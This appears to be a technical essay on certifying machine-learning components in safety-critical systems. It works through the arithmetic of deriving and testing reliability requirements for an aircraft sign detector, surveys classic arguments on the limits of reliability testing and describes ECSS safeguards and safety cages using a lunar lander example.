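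The two positions differ partly in emphasis. EASA's objectives, which share many concepts with the draft standard, already include tests of the model that runs on the aircraft. A poor model should fail those tests even if its paperwork is good. But the tests can detect only failures common enough to appear in the test data, so for rare failures the argument still depends heavily on the process.

The sign-reader study provides some evidence that checking helps. When Dmitriev and colleagues examined the network's failures, they most often found too few training images of a particular condition, or boxes drawn imprecisely around signs in the simulated data. After they corrected these problems, the network reached its target. However, the study had no comparison team that skipped the checks, and the researchers measured the improvement on the same images they had used to find the problems.

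A direct test would be to have several teams develop the same function at levels C and D, then compare the versions' failure rates on new data. Neither the committee's slides nor Bezzecchi and colleagues cite such an experiment. Too few learned functions have been approved for service records to provide an answer. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such functions confidently.

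A more modest justification for grading is that extra work can give engineers better knowledge of a model they already have, even if it does not improve the model. Calculating a generalisation bound does not change the weights, but it may show that the evidence is too weak for the intended use. The team can then collect more data, restrict the operating conditions or add a safeguard. On this view, a higher level should first require more independent test data and better measurements of the deployed model. Analysing the stability of the training process would matter less for a frozen model, but would become useful again when the team retrains it.

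## From a system safety target to a requirement on the model

An assurance level sets how thoroughly a team must work, but not how many images a model may get wrong. The team has to derive that number from the limit on how often the system's failure condition may occur. Shahbeigi and Hawkins surveyed the field and found that little work had tried to connect the two systematically. Pai does so for the system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs, working step by step from an hourly limit to the number of test images.

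### From the hourly limit to a budget for missed signs

A forward-facing camera sends video through pre-processing software to a neural network, which detects whether each image contains a No Entry sign. Post-processing combines the results from multiple images to determine whether a sign is there. If so, a controller triggers the aircraft's flight warning system to alert the crew. The ML component includes everything between the camera and the controller.

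Pai analyses this chain with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure condition and branches down into its possible causes. Here the failure condition is a false or missing warning. The flight warning system may show the wrong indication, other hardware may fail, or the controller may malfunction, for example because it received a wrong output from the ML component. The system has no second channel, so any one of these causes is enough to produce the failure condition. If the causes are rare, the probability of the failure condition is roughly the sum of their probabilities, so engineers have to divide its limit among them.

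As is standard practice, the tree leaves out errors in conventional software, but it includes errors of the ML component and gives them a probability, as if they were random hardware failures. Pai acknowledges that this departs from convention and justifies it by treating the probability as the share of inputs on which the frozen network fails.

The budgets come from an earlier study of the same system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They rated the failure as Minor because pilots also look for the signs. The limit is therefore 10⁻³ failures per flight hour, or 4 per 1,000 flights for an average flight of four hours. They allotted a tenth of this to missed signs, or 4 per 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so the limit for each sign is 2 in 10,000. Pai states this as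 a limit per taxi operation, which fits if the aircraft passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

### Twelve images, one decision

When the pilot is braking, the system has about 1.2 seconds to detect a sign, and the network processes 12 images in that time. The post-processing confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of those images, consecutive or not. If the network misses it in seven or more, the crew gets no warning.

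Pai treats the 12 images like 12 tosses of a biased coin. If the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability *p*, and the misses are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7, 8, …, 12.

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are misses. For seven misses it is 792. With a per-image miss rate of 10%, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.0000468. The remaining terms bring the total to 0.0000502, so the system misses about 5 signs in 100,000. The budget is 2 in 10,000, or 20 in 100,000. The system would just meet this budget at a per-image miss rate of about 12.4%, and Pai requires 10% to leave a margin.

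A network with a 10% miss rate, or 90% recall, would be enough here to warn the crew of 99.995% of signs, though a developer comparing image detectors might reject it. The number of missed signs changes sharply with the miss rate *p*, because the largest term in the formula contains *p* to the seventh power. Halving the miss rate to 5% cuts the number of missed signs about a hundredfold, and doubling it to 20% raises the number to 390 in 100,000.

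The permitted miss rate also depends on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, requiring seven detections would lower it to about 8%, and requiring only five would raise it to about 17%. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and a miss rate of up to 19%. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare, and Pai objects that they gave little justification for using it. Under the binomial formula, five detections and a 19% miss rate give about 40 missed signs in 100,000, twice the budget.

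### How many test images

Nobody can observe the network's true miss rate. A team can only measure the rate on test images and work out how far off it might be. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for a model chosen without using the test data. With *n* independent samples, the probability that the measured and true rates differ by more than a tolerance ε is at most

δ = 2 × e^(−2*n*ε²), which rearranges to *n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

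Pai sets the tolerance to half the gap between the required 10% and the limit of 12.4%, or 0.012, and sets δ to 0.001. The numerator is then ln 2,000, or 7.60, and the denominator is 0.000288, so the team needs 26,393 samples. If the network misses 10% of them, the team can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%. At that rate, the system would miss about 10 signs in 100,000, which is half the budget.

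Neither the tolerance nor δ follows from the safety target. Pai picks δ to be of roughly the same order as the target, but another engineer could defend a different value. The tolerance affects the sample size more, since halving it would quadruple the sample to about 105,600. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. Pai suggests the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative, which would need only about 6,800 samples at the same tolerance and confidence.

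Teams can easily overlook the requirement that the samples be independent. Twelve images from one approach show the same sign in the same light. A team that counted each image separately could collect 26,400 images from only 2,200 approaches, but it could no longer claim 99.9% confidence. A cautious team would use one image from each of 26,400 approaches.

In this form, the calculation cannot also set the size of the training set, although Pai suggests that it could. Training selects a network for doing well on the training data, so a bound based on that data has to allow for all the other networks that training might have produced. This makes the bound much looser for a deep network.

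### How the aircraft changes the requirement

The limit of 12.4% depends on the camera and the aircraft as well as the budget. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's reaction and the braking leave only 19 of the 85 metres for detecting the sign. Anything that changes this distance, or the number of images the network processes over it, changes the requirement. The table applies the binomial formula to three such changes, with the same budget and with detections required in half of the images each time.

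| Design | Images | Detections needed | Highest permitted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 | 6 | 12.4% |
| Camera can resolve signs only from 76 metres | 6 | 3 | 6.2% |
| Aircraft taxis at no more than 25 knots | 24 | 12 | 19.8% |
| Camera and network run twice as fast | 24 | 12 | 19.8% |

A network with a miss rate of 10% would therefore pass with one camera and fail with another. A supplier who promises 90% recall also needs to state the speed, range and image rate for which that is enough.

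The last two rows contain the same figure, but it is justified only for the slower aircraft. At 25 knots, the system has about 2.5 seconds to detect the sign, and the view changes as the aircraft approaches. Under the formula, doubling the image rate at 30 knots relaxes the requirement just as much, but the 12 added images are almost copies of the others. If the network misses a sign in one image, it will probably miss it again a twentieth of a second later.

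### When misses come together

Misses can be linked in the original 12 images as well as in the copies, because glare, fog or a dirty lens can hide a sign for the whole approach. The next table keeps the miss rate at 10% per image and changes only how the misses are linked.

| How the misses occur | Missed signs per 100,000 | Compared with the budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 5 | A quarter |
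| In pairs of successive images | 127 | 6 times |
| In groups of three successive images | 370 | 18 times |
| In all 12 images or none | 10,000 | 500 times |

Measuring the miss rate per image would give 10% in every row. Even if the network's result changed only with every second image, the system would exceed its budget sixfold.

The system can exceed its budget if the network misses every image of even a few signs. Suppose the network misses every image of one sign in 1,000, and otherwise misses images independently, with an overall miss rate of 10%. The system then misses about 105 signs in 100,000, five times the budget, and nearly all of these are signs that the network never detected.

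EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with Daedalean, describes the same difficulty for systems in which a network processes single images and conventional software combines the results over time. The report favours this division because it keeps the learned part small. But the usual analysis of combining results this way assumes that the network makes no systematic errors and its errors are uncorrelated from one image to the next. The report advises developers to correct the training data where they find systematic errors and, if that does not work, to identify the conditions in which the errors occur and handle those conditions another way.

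The coin-toss model also assumes that *p* is the same on every approach. Pai defends this by saying that all images come from the same distribution, so the average miss rate is constant unless the distribution drifts. However, a constant average can hide large differences between approaches, as it did for the object detector that Herd and colleagues tested in different weather and light. If one approach in ten is in low sun, and the network misses 28% of images on those approaches and 8% on the rest, the average is still 10%. Even with independent misses within each approach, the system would miss about 268 signs in 100,000, which is over 13 times the budget, and all but one of them would be in low sun.

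### Specifying is not verifying

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but says that assuming independence serves only to write the requirements, not to show that the component meets them. The team has to verify the component on realistic, correlated image sequences. He also argues that random misses lie between ideal behaviour and the worst case of consistent failure, so requirements based on them are the minimum needed.

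The first part of the reply is sound for the component as a whole. Pai's first requirement is that the component miss fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs. Tests on complete approaches would count every sign it missed, whether the misses came singly or together, so an engineer who relied on these tests would not need the binomial formula to be correct.

This does not justify the 10% limit on the network. A network that missed every image of one sign in ten would satisfy that limit but exceed the budget 500-fold. Conversely, a network that missed exactly every second image would have a miss rate of 50%, yet it would always produce six detections and the system would never miss a sign. The limit is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Assuming that misses are random is also not cautious, since even misses that come in pairs do more harm. The 10% limit is useful during development for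 rejecting weak networks with little effort, but it cannot replace a test of the component.

Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of misses over a whole window to 18.7%, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. Applied to every window, this limit would allow at most two misses out of 12, although the system can tolerate six. A network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 10% would exceed the limit in about 11% of windows.

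To show by direct testing, with 99.9% confidence, that the component misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs, a team would need about 34,500 independent approaches without a miss, and more if the component missed any. That is not much more than the 26,400 approaches needed to check the network properly with one image from each. But the target for a Minor failure condition is lenient, and a target ten times stricter would need ten times as many approaches.

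In their lane-keeping study, Shahbeigi and colleagues account for persistent errors in the requirements from the start. They distinguish errors that are only more likely to continue from errors with a fixed trigger, such as a gap in the training data. They assume that an error with a fixed trigger is certain to continue until somebody fixes it. A probability limit does not help with such errors, so developers have to eliminate them. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, developers must repeat the safety process. Shahbeigi and colleagues also require that the lane detector go fewer than 94 frames in a row without a detection.

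The sign detector could have a similar requirement. If ordinary scattered misses already account for 5 missed signs in 100,000, the network may completely miss at most another 15. Developers could not find such signs from their existing count of missed images, but they could search for them by testing the network on approaches to signs in glare, rain or poor light, and set a separate limit for each condition.

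### The missing limit on false alarms

Pai considers only approaches where a real No Entry sign is present, and assumes that nothing else in view resembles one. A network that found every real sign but also reported signs on empty taxiways would meet all ten of his requirements. He acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic, and plans to extend the method to false detections and wrong classifications. Shahbeigi and colleagues limit false detections of lane markings through their requirement on precision.

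In the fault tree, the budget of 2 in 10,000 covers both missed signs and false confirmations, but Pai gives all of it to missed signs. An equal split would lower the highest permitted miss rate from 12.4% to about 11.1%, so the chosen 10% would still pass. Keeping false confirmations within their half could be harder, because the system has many more opportunities to falsely confirm a sign than to miss one.

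Suppose an aircraft taxis for ten minutes, which is 500 windows of 12 images, and the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images. If these errors were independent, requiring six detections would produce about 5.6 false confirmations per 1,000 taxi operations, 28 times the entire budget. Requiring five, as in the earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues, would produce about 92. Allowing more misses therefore requires a network with fewer false detections, and a requirement on recall alone does not capture that trade-off.

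## How much testing a model can prove

To show directly that the taxiing system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, a team would need about 34,500 approaches without a miss. The same rule applies to any target. A team could demonstrate a lenient failure rate within months, but the tests for the strictest aviation targets would take thousands of years.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence makes *n* large enough that a system this unreliable would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

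(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For equipment that runs continuously, hours replace trials.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running day and night | 100 units running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
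| Below 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| Below 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Aviation limits Major failure conditions to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing that a component meets this limit takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 units could complete in about four months. The limit for Hazardous failure conditions is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would take the same 100 units 34 years. Testing therefore becomes impractical just above level C, the highest level EASA currently allows for ML components in aircraft, although EASA gives other reasons for stopping there.

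These figures are also minimums. If one failure occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7/*p*. A system needs a true failure rate far below the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. At half the limit, it will fail the test 78% of the time, and even at a tenth of the limit it will fail 26% of the time.

### The arguments of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 applied this reasoning to conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait on average for a first failure. Their example system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, or about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running ten copies would wait about 114,000 years, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years. The calculation assumes that every input is equally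 likely to cause a failure and that the copies run in real operating conditions.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. But those tests would use about 400 million inputs, and someone would need to know the right answer for each. For a learned model, such as one that reads a few medical scans a day, the shortage is likely to be in labelled data rather than computing time.

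Extrapolating from the progress of debugging does not solve the problem either. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug, and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, they would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Engineers can also run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote, but the calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably reveal no joint failure. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program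 on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester may reasonably believe after a test without failures. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a system with *t*₀ failure-free hours will run for another *t* hours is

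*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. To have an even chance of another billion failure-free hours, the tester must already have seen a billion. These figures assume a constant failure rate and test conditions that match those of use.

A tester with good reasons to trust the system can end up more confident, but must have most of that confidence before the test. One such reason could be that the same development method has worked before. If the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the tester knows nothing else about it, the estimated chance of success next time is 11/12. The remaining 1 in 12 chance that the new system will miss its target is far too high for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

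Other writers have often said that Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. The two researchers denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the developer can afford.

### Miles on the road

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied similar calculations to self-driving cars. They used human driving in the United States in 2013 as the benchmark and assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

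| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (human rate 77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 3.9 million miles, 2 months |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 125 million miles, 5.7 years |
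| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles, 500 years | 161 million miles, 7.3 years |

The figures in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock assume that the cars' failure rate stays constant and treat the human rate as exactly known. But people under-report injuries, and the human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would increase the required mileage.

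A larger fleet could cover the distance sooner. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, but a fleet that large would probably consist of cars the public was already using, so the evidence would arrive after the decision to release them.

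Evidence from operating fleets also proves more about common harms than about rare ones. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. According to The Drive, the taxis covered about 50 million miles in the period studied. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the zero-failure rule would show only that the death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate in 2013.

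Injuries happen often enough to compare with a human benchmark. By Waymo's own count, 5 of its crashes with any reported injury involved pedestrians, compared with 66 for the benchmark. Waymo (2025) cautions that its serious-injury results are statistically significant but rest on a small number of events. Outsiders cannot easily make the same comparison for every company because US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, as IIHS points out.

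### What is different about learned models

The zero-failure rule applies only if each kind of input appears as often in testing as it will in use. Suppose a landing network detects the runway on all 30,000 test approaches, which supports a claim that its miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. If 1% of real approaches are over snow and the test set contains none, the result does not cover them. If the network misses half of the snowy runways, its true miss rate is 0.5%, or 50 times the claimed limit. Adding more test approaches without snow would make the claim look stronger but would not correct the error.

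The rule also assumes independent samples, and images from the same journey are not independent. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. For *n* images in groups of *m*, with an average correlation ρ between errors in the same group, it is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If 3,000 images come from 100 journeys of 30 images each and ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 194 independent images. A test with no failures would then support a failure rate below roughly 1.5% rather than 0.1%. The team also has to estimate ρ, which is difficult if the model made few or no errors in the test.

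Labels can also limit what a test proves. Goodloe notes that a test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct, is hard to build when the examples are the only specification. If a human labeller and the network both overlook the same distant runway, the test counts the miss as a success. To support a failure rate of one in a million, the team would need strong evidence that such shared mistakes are even rarer.

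Retraining a network restarts the count of operating hours, because it can change the output on any input, including those the network previously handled correctly. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to ordinary software, since a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night collects 73,000 hours in a month. If the developer retrains the model every month, the current version's own driving cannot support a failure rate below about 4 in 100,000 hours, however many years the fleet runs.

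In many applications, developers cannot stop retraining. The National Academies committee expects systems in open environments to keep encountering new kinds of objects, even within their intended operating conditions, and wants developers to collect data on these objects and retrain. Retraining keeps a model suitable for use but makes its earlier test results out of date. Developers can test each new version on old recordings, but if they keep adjusting the model to pass, the recordings no longer provide an independent test.

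### Adding evidence from before the test

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, so a more realistic question than Kalra and Paddock's is how far test driving raises the confidence that engineers already have. Conservative Bayesian inference can calculate this without a complete prior belief. Engineers state only what they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior belief that fits their statement.

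Suppose they are 90% sure that the true failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit *p*. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of the limit and a 10% chance that it is just above the limit, where it would be hardest to detect. After *n* failure-free trials, their confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

0.9 e^(−0.1*np*) / (0.9 e^(−0.1*np*) + 0.1 e^(−*np*)).

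This reaches 95% after 0.83/*p* trials, compared with 3/*p* under the zero-failure rule. For road deaths, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to about 76 million. For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, 100 units would still have to run for about 950 years.

The result depends heavily on the prior statement. If the engineers were only 50% sure, they would need 3.3/*p* trials. If they were 90% sure that the rate met the limit, but could not say that it was any better than the limit, no number of failure-free trials would raise their guaranteed confidence. The conclusion follows from the prior statement and the test, but the engineers still have to justify the 90%, and for a new learned function they have few comparable systems to draw on.

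### Simulation and statistical verifiers

Simulation can test a model for far more hours than a fleet can drive. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. But they pointed out that confidence then depends on whether engineers can trust the simulated environment and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct. A billion simulated hours show how the model performs in the simulator. To apply the result to a real aircraft, engineers must assume that the model fails about as often on real images as on simulated ones.

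Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weighting the results by how often those conditions really occur. Suppose a certain combination of fog and low sun occurs on 1 approach in 10,000, and a network fails on 1% of those approaches and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. Producing ten failures would take about 10 million random runs, but only about 1,000 runs in that fog and low sun.

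Saving simulation runs this way depends on knowing the conditions in which the network fails. If it also fails once in 100,000 approaches in ordinary weather, its true failure rate is 11 times the estimate. The team would again need about 3 million failure-free runs to show by random simulation that failures in ordinary weather are rarer than one in a million.

Statistical verifiers search for the dangerous conditions automatically. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) builds on a verifier that Moss and others had demonstrated on simulated camera-based landings. Engineers describe the operating conditions with numerical parameters. The verifier chooses informative combinations of parameter values, simulates them and fits a surrogate, a fast approximation of how the system's success or failure depends on the parameters.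 It then uses the surrogate to estimate the overall probability of failure.

The method needs no access to the network's internal structure, so it can handle networks too large for formal proof. It produces an estimate that depends on the simulator, the stated frequencies of the conditions and the surrogate's accuracy between the points tested. The network could fail in a narrow range of conditions between those points. The verifier also cannot find a failure caused by something the parameters do not describe, such as an unfamiliar vehicle on the runway.

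### Formal verification

Formal verification can prove that a network has a property for every input in a defined region. In Goodloe's notation, the verifier has to show that φ(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true for every *x* in *D*, where *f* is the network, *D* is the input region and φ is the property. If it succeeds, there is no failure rate left to estimate for that property in that region. Formal verification is therefore the only one of these methods that can replace the billion hours of testing rather than reduce them.

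Exact methods turn the network into a set of constraints and search for an input that violates the property. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Each unit has two cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A small input region makes the search easier because many units stay in one case throughout the region, which lets the verifier rule out most combinations.

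Faster methods calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output, but it can be wider than necessary. For example, if two units both output *x*, and *x* lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0. A method that tracks only each unit's range would calculate a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. Such a method will never prove a false property, but the excess width can prevent it from proving a true one, and can grow from layer to layer.

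Researchers have successfully used exact verifiers on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers were still slow and worked only on small networks of simple design. In 2025 the National Academies committee found that methods for certifying robustness do not scale to large, deep networks and cover only restricted kinds of disturbance, so engineers have to rely on testing to verify those networks.

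Even if engineers could verify larger networks, they would still have to work out what to prove. For a collision-avoidance network with a few numerical inputs, they can write a safety property and check it over the whole range of inputs. For a runway detector, they can prove local robustness, which covers only small changes to one image and can hold even if the detector's answer is wrong.

Proofs also rest on assumptions about the world. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof can contain an error, and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in use. For a neural network, the description has to match the weights and the arithmetic of the computer that runs it. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Such data would have helped engineers decide how much to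 trust a proof.

### Claiming less or sharing the claim

In 1993 Butler and Finelli described two unappealing options for software whose required reliability is too high to demonstrate by testing. Engineers could relax the requirement to a failure rate that tests can demonstrate, or stop trying to demonstrate the required rate by experiment. Civil aviation chose the second option for conventional software and relies on disciplined development. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice does not show that the software has achieved the required rate. They reported in 2011 that other engineers regard any such number for design faults as self-delusion.

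For learned models the second course is harder to defend, because developers expect errors to remain even after careful work. The remaining option is to claim less reliability for the model. A regulator can openly decide that a higher failure rate is a tolerable risk, or restrict the model to functions where a modest failure rate is acceptable. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini in 1993 assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence of its reliability.

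If the system needs a lower error rate than tests of the network can support, other parts have to catch enough of the network's errors to reach it. Suppose a landing function may give a dangerous position on at most 1 approach in 10 million, and tests support only 1 in 10,000 for the network. A separate check would then have to catch at least 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors. To demonstrate this with the zero-failure rule, the team would have to run the check on about 3,000 of the network's real errors and catch them all. At 1 error in 10,000 approaches, collecting that many would take 30 million approaches, the same number as testing the whole system directly. The check reduces the testing needed only if engineers can produce realistic errors on purpose, or can justify from the check's design that it does not fail in the same conditions as the network.

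## How qualification changes the design around the model

When tests cannot show that a model is reliable enough, or would cost too much, engineers can change the system so that less depends on the model. They might add a second sensor, let simpler software overrule the model, or prohibit use of the system in fog. The ECSS handbook for space systems describes how to choose such changes and how they affect the assurance required for each part.

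### Moving criticality to a safeguard

ECSS puts ML components into the same four categories as ordinary space software, from A, the most critical, to D. The category depends on how severe the function's worst failure would be and on whether a compensating provision (hardware, software or a procedure outside the component) prevents the component's failure from causing that harm.

| Worst failure of the function | Software with no provision | Software with an adequate provision | Software inside the provision |
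|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B | A |
| Critical | B | C | B |
| Major | C | D | C |
| Minor or negligible | D | – | – |

A provision is adequate if it meets the requirements of two other ECSS standards, on dependability and safety. An adequate provision lowers the software's category by one step, and a second provision does not lower it further. If the provision is itself software, it takes the category that the original software would have had without it, so the criticality moves to the provision. A hardware provision, such as a switch that cuts the power when the current is too high, adds no new category A software, which is a good reason to use one where it would work.

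The handbook covers ML in every category except A. If a function's failure would be Catastrophic, a team that follows the handbook must therefore add a provision or do without ML. The provision cannot be a second learned model, because that model would be in category A. For less severe functions, ECSS also advises against using a second learned model as the provision: "Do not mitigate ML with more ML".

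Moving the criticality from the model to a safeguard is worthwhile if the safeguard is easier to qualify. A rule that closes a valve above a certain pressure may take only a few lines of code, and engineers can trace each line to a requirement. If the safeguard needed a large, complicated program, qualifying it at category A might cost more than the model saves.

All of this is guidance, and ECSS notes that space agencies have no finished standard for qualifying AI, so each project has to define its own. A follow-on standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, is meant to cover the engineering, verification and validation of ML software. ECSS listed it in a chart dated October 2024, and a year later ECSS (2025) still marked it as a new document "in production or planned". ESA describes a research project that tried out a verification process on satellite telemetry, camera-based navigation and Earth observation.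 The team sees the project as a step towards an industry-wide standard.

### Redesigning a lunar lander

The handbook's main example is a lander that uses a learned model to estimate its height above the Moon from lidar measurements. The flight software uses this estimate to decide when to fire the engine to slow down.

Engineers begin with a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they treat the model as a black box. They consider what would happen if the model gave no output, a wrong output or a late one, or if it received too little data or values that were wrong or out of range. They can do this before anyone has trained the model, because the analysis covers only its inputs and outputs.

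Overestimating the lander's height is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the lander descends at 50 metres per second and the engine can slow it by 2 metres per second squared, after allowing for gravity. It then needs 50² / (2 × 2), or 625 metres, to stop. If the model overestimates the height by 100 metres, the engine fires at 525 metres and the lander hits the ground at 20 metres per second. If the model underestimates the height by 100 metres, the lander stops 100 metres above the ground. Descending the rest of the way at 2 metres per second takes 50 seconds, and supporting the lander's weight for that long uses nearly as much fuel as the braking did.

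ECSS therefore concentrates on the late burn and considers an early one tolerable if the lander has enough spare fuel and time. Without spare fuel, an early burn could also end in a crash, so the fuel reserve is part of the safety case.

The handbook discusses four additions to the design:

1. A second sensor, such as another lidar or a camera. Another lidar helps if the first one breaks, while a camera may also help in conditions that mislead both lidars. With three sensors, software can take a vote.
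2. A classical estimator, which calculates the height in parallel without machine learning. ECSS assumes that it is less precise than the model.
3. An input check, which compares the incoming data with the data used to train and test the model.
4. A gate, which passes one of the two heights to the flight software. If the estimates are close, it can use the model's. If they differ, the result of the input check helps to determine which one it uses.

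Near the surface, where little time remains to correct a mistake, ECSS suggests giving the classical estimator more weight.

The handbook does not specify how far apart the two estimates may be, although this determines how much protection the gate gives. Suppose the classical estimator is always within 30 metres of the true height and the model is normally within 5. To avoid alarms when both are working normally, the gate has to accept differences of up to 35 metres. But if the classical estimator reads 30 metres too high, the model can read 65 metres too high without raising an alarm, and the lander would hit the ground at 16 metres per second. To prevent this, engineers would have to plan every burn with a 65-metre margin, whereas a lander with only the classical estimator would need 30 metres.

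The gate could instead always use the lower of the two heights. A margin of 30 metres would then be enough again, but the lander would brake early more often. In both designs, the guaranteed performance depends on the classical estimator, so the model can make a typical landing more precise but cannot improve the worst case.

The handbook does not assign software categories to the lander. Applying its table gives the following result:

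| Lander | Severity of a crash | Model alone | Model with an adequate safeguard | Software in the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed, crash counted as loss of the mission | Critical | B | C | B |
| Uncrewed, crash counted as loss of the system | Catastrophic | A | B | A |
| Crewed | Catastrophic | A | B | A |

The uncrewed lander has two rows because the handbook is inconsistent about it. The text says a crash would probably be Critical, but the severity table lists "loss of system" as Catastrophic. A team has to decide early whether the lander alone counts as the system, because this determines whether the handbook allows the model to work without a safeguard.

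On a crewed lander, the model needs a safeguard, and any software in that safeguard is in category A. That includes the classical estimator, the gate and, if the gate relies on it, the input check. Many methods for recognising unfamiliar data are learned, so the team would need a simpler one, such as checking that each measurement lies within a fixed range.

A human can also be a safeguard if there is time to act. A crew aboard a lunar lander might take over the controls, but an operator on Earth could hardly help, because a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel from the Moon to Earth and back. In that time, a lander descending at 50 metres per second drops about 130 metres, not counting the operator's reaction time.

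In the last step, engineers check whether the new design is feasible. The lander may not be able to carry another sensor, or its computer may be too slow to run both estimators. In either case, the engineers would have to choose different safeguards and repeat the analysis, since each new safeguard can fail in new ways.

### Safety cages

ECSS calls such an arrangement a safety cage. Monitored rules and interventions around the model stop its output from leading to a dangerous state. Engineers first define the states they must prevent. They then choose a safety invariant, a condition that, while it holds, leaves enough room to avoid those states. Finally, they write rules that trigger an intervention before the system violates the invariant.

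Suppose a model controls the pressure in a spacecraft's fuel pipes, which can burst at 30 bar, and engineers choose "below 25 bar" as the invariant. One rule could block any command to raise the pressure above 22 bar. ECSS calls this an inhibition because it prevents a change. Another rule could open a relief valve at 24 bar, which is an action because it forces a change. If the engineers set the limits too low, the cage will stop the model from doing useful work, but if they set them too high, the valve may open too late.

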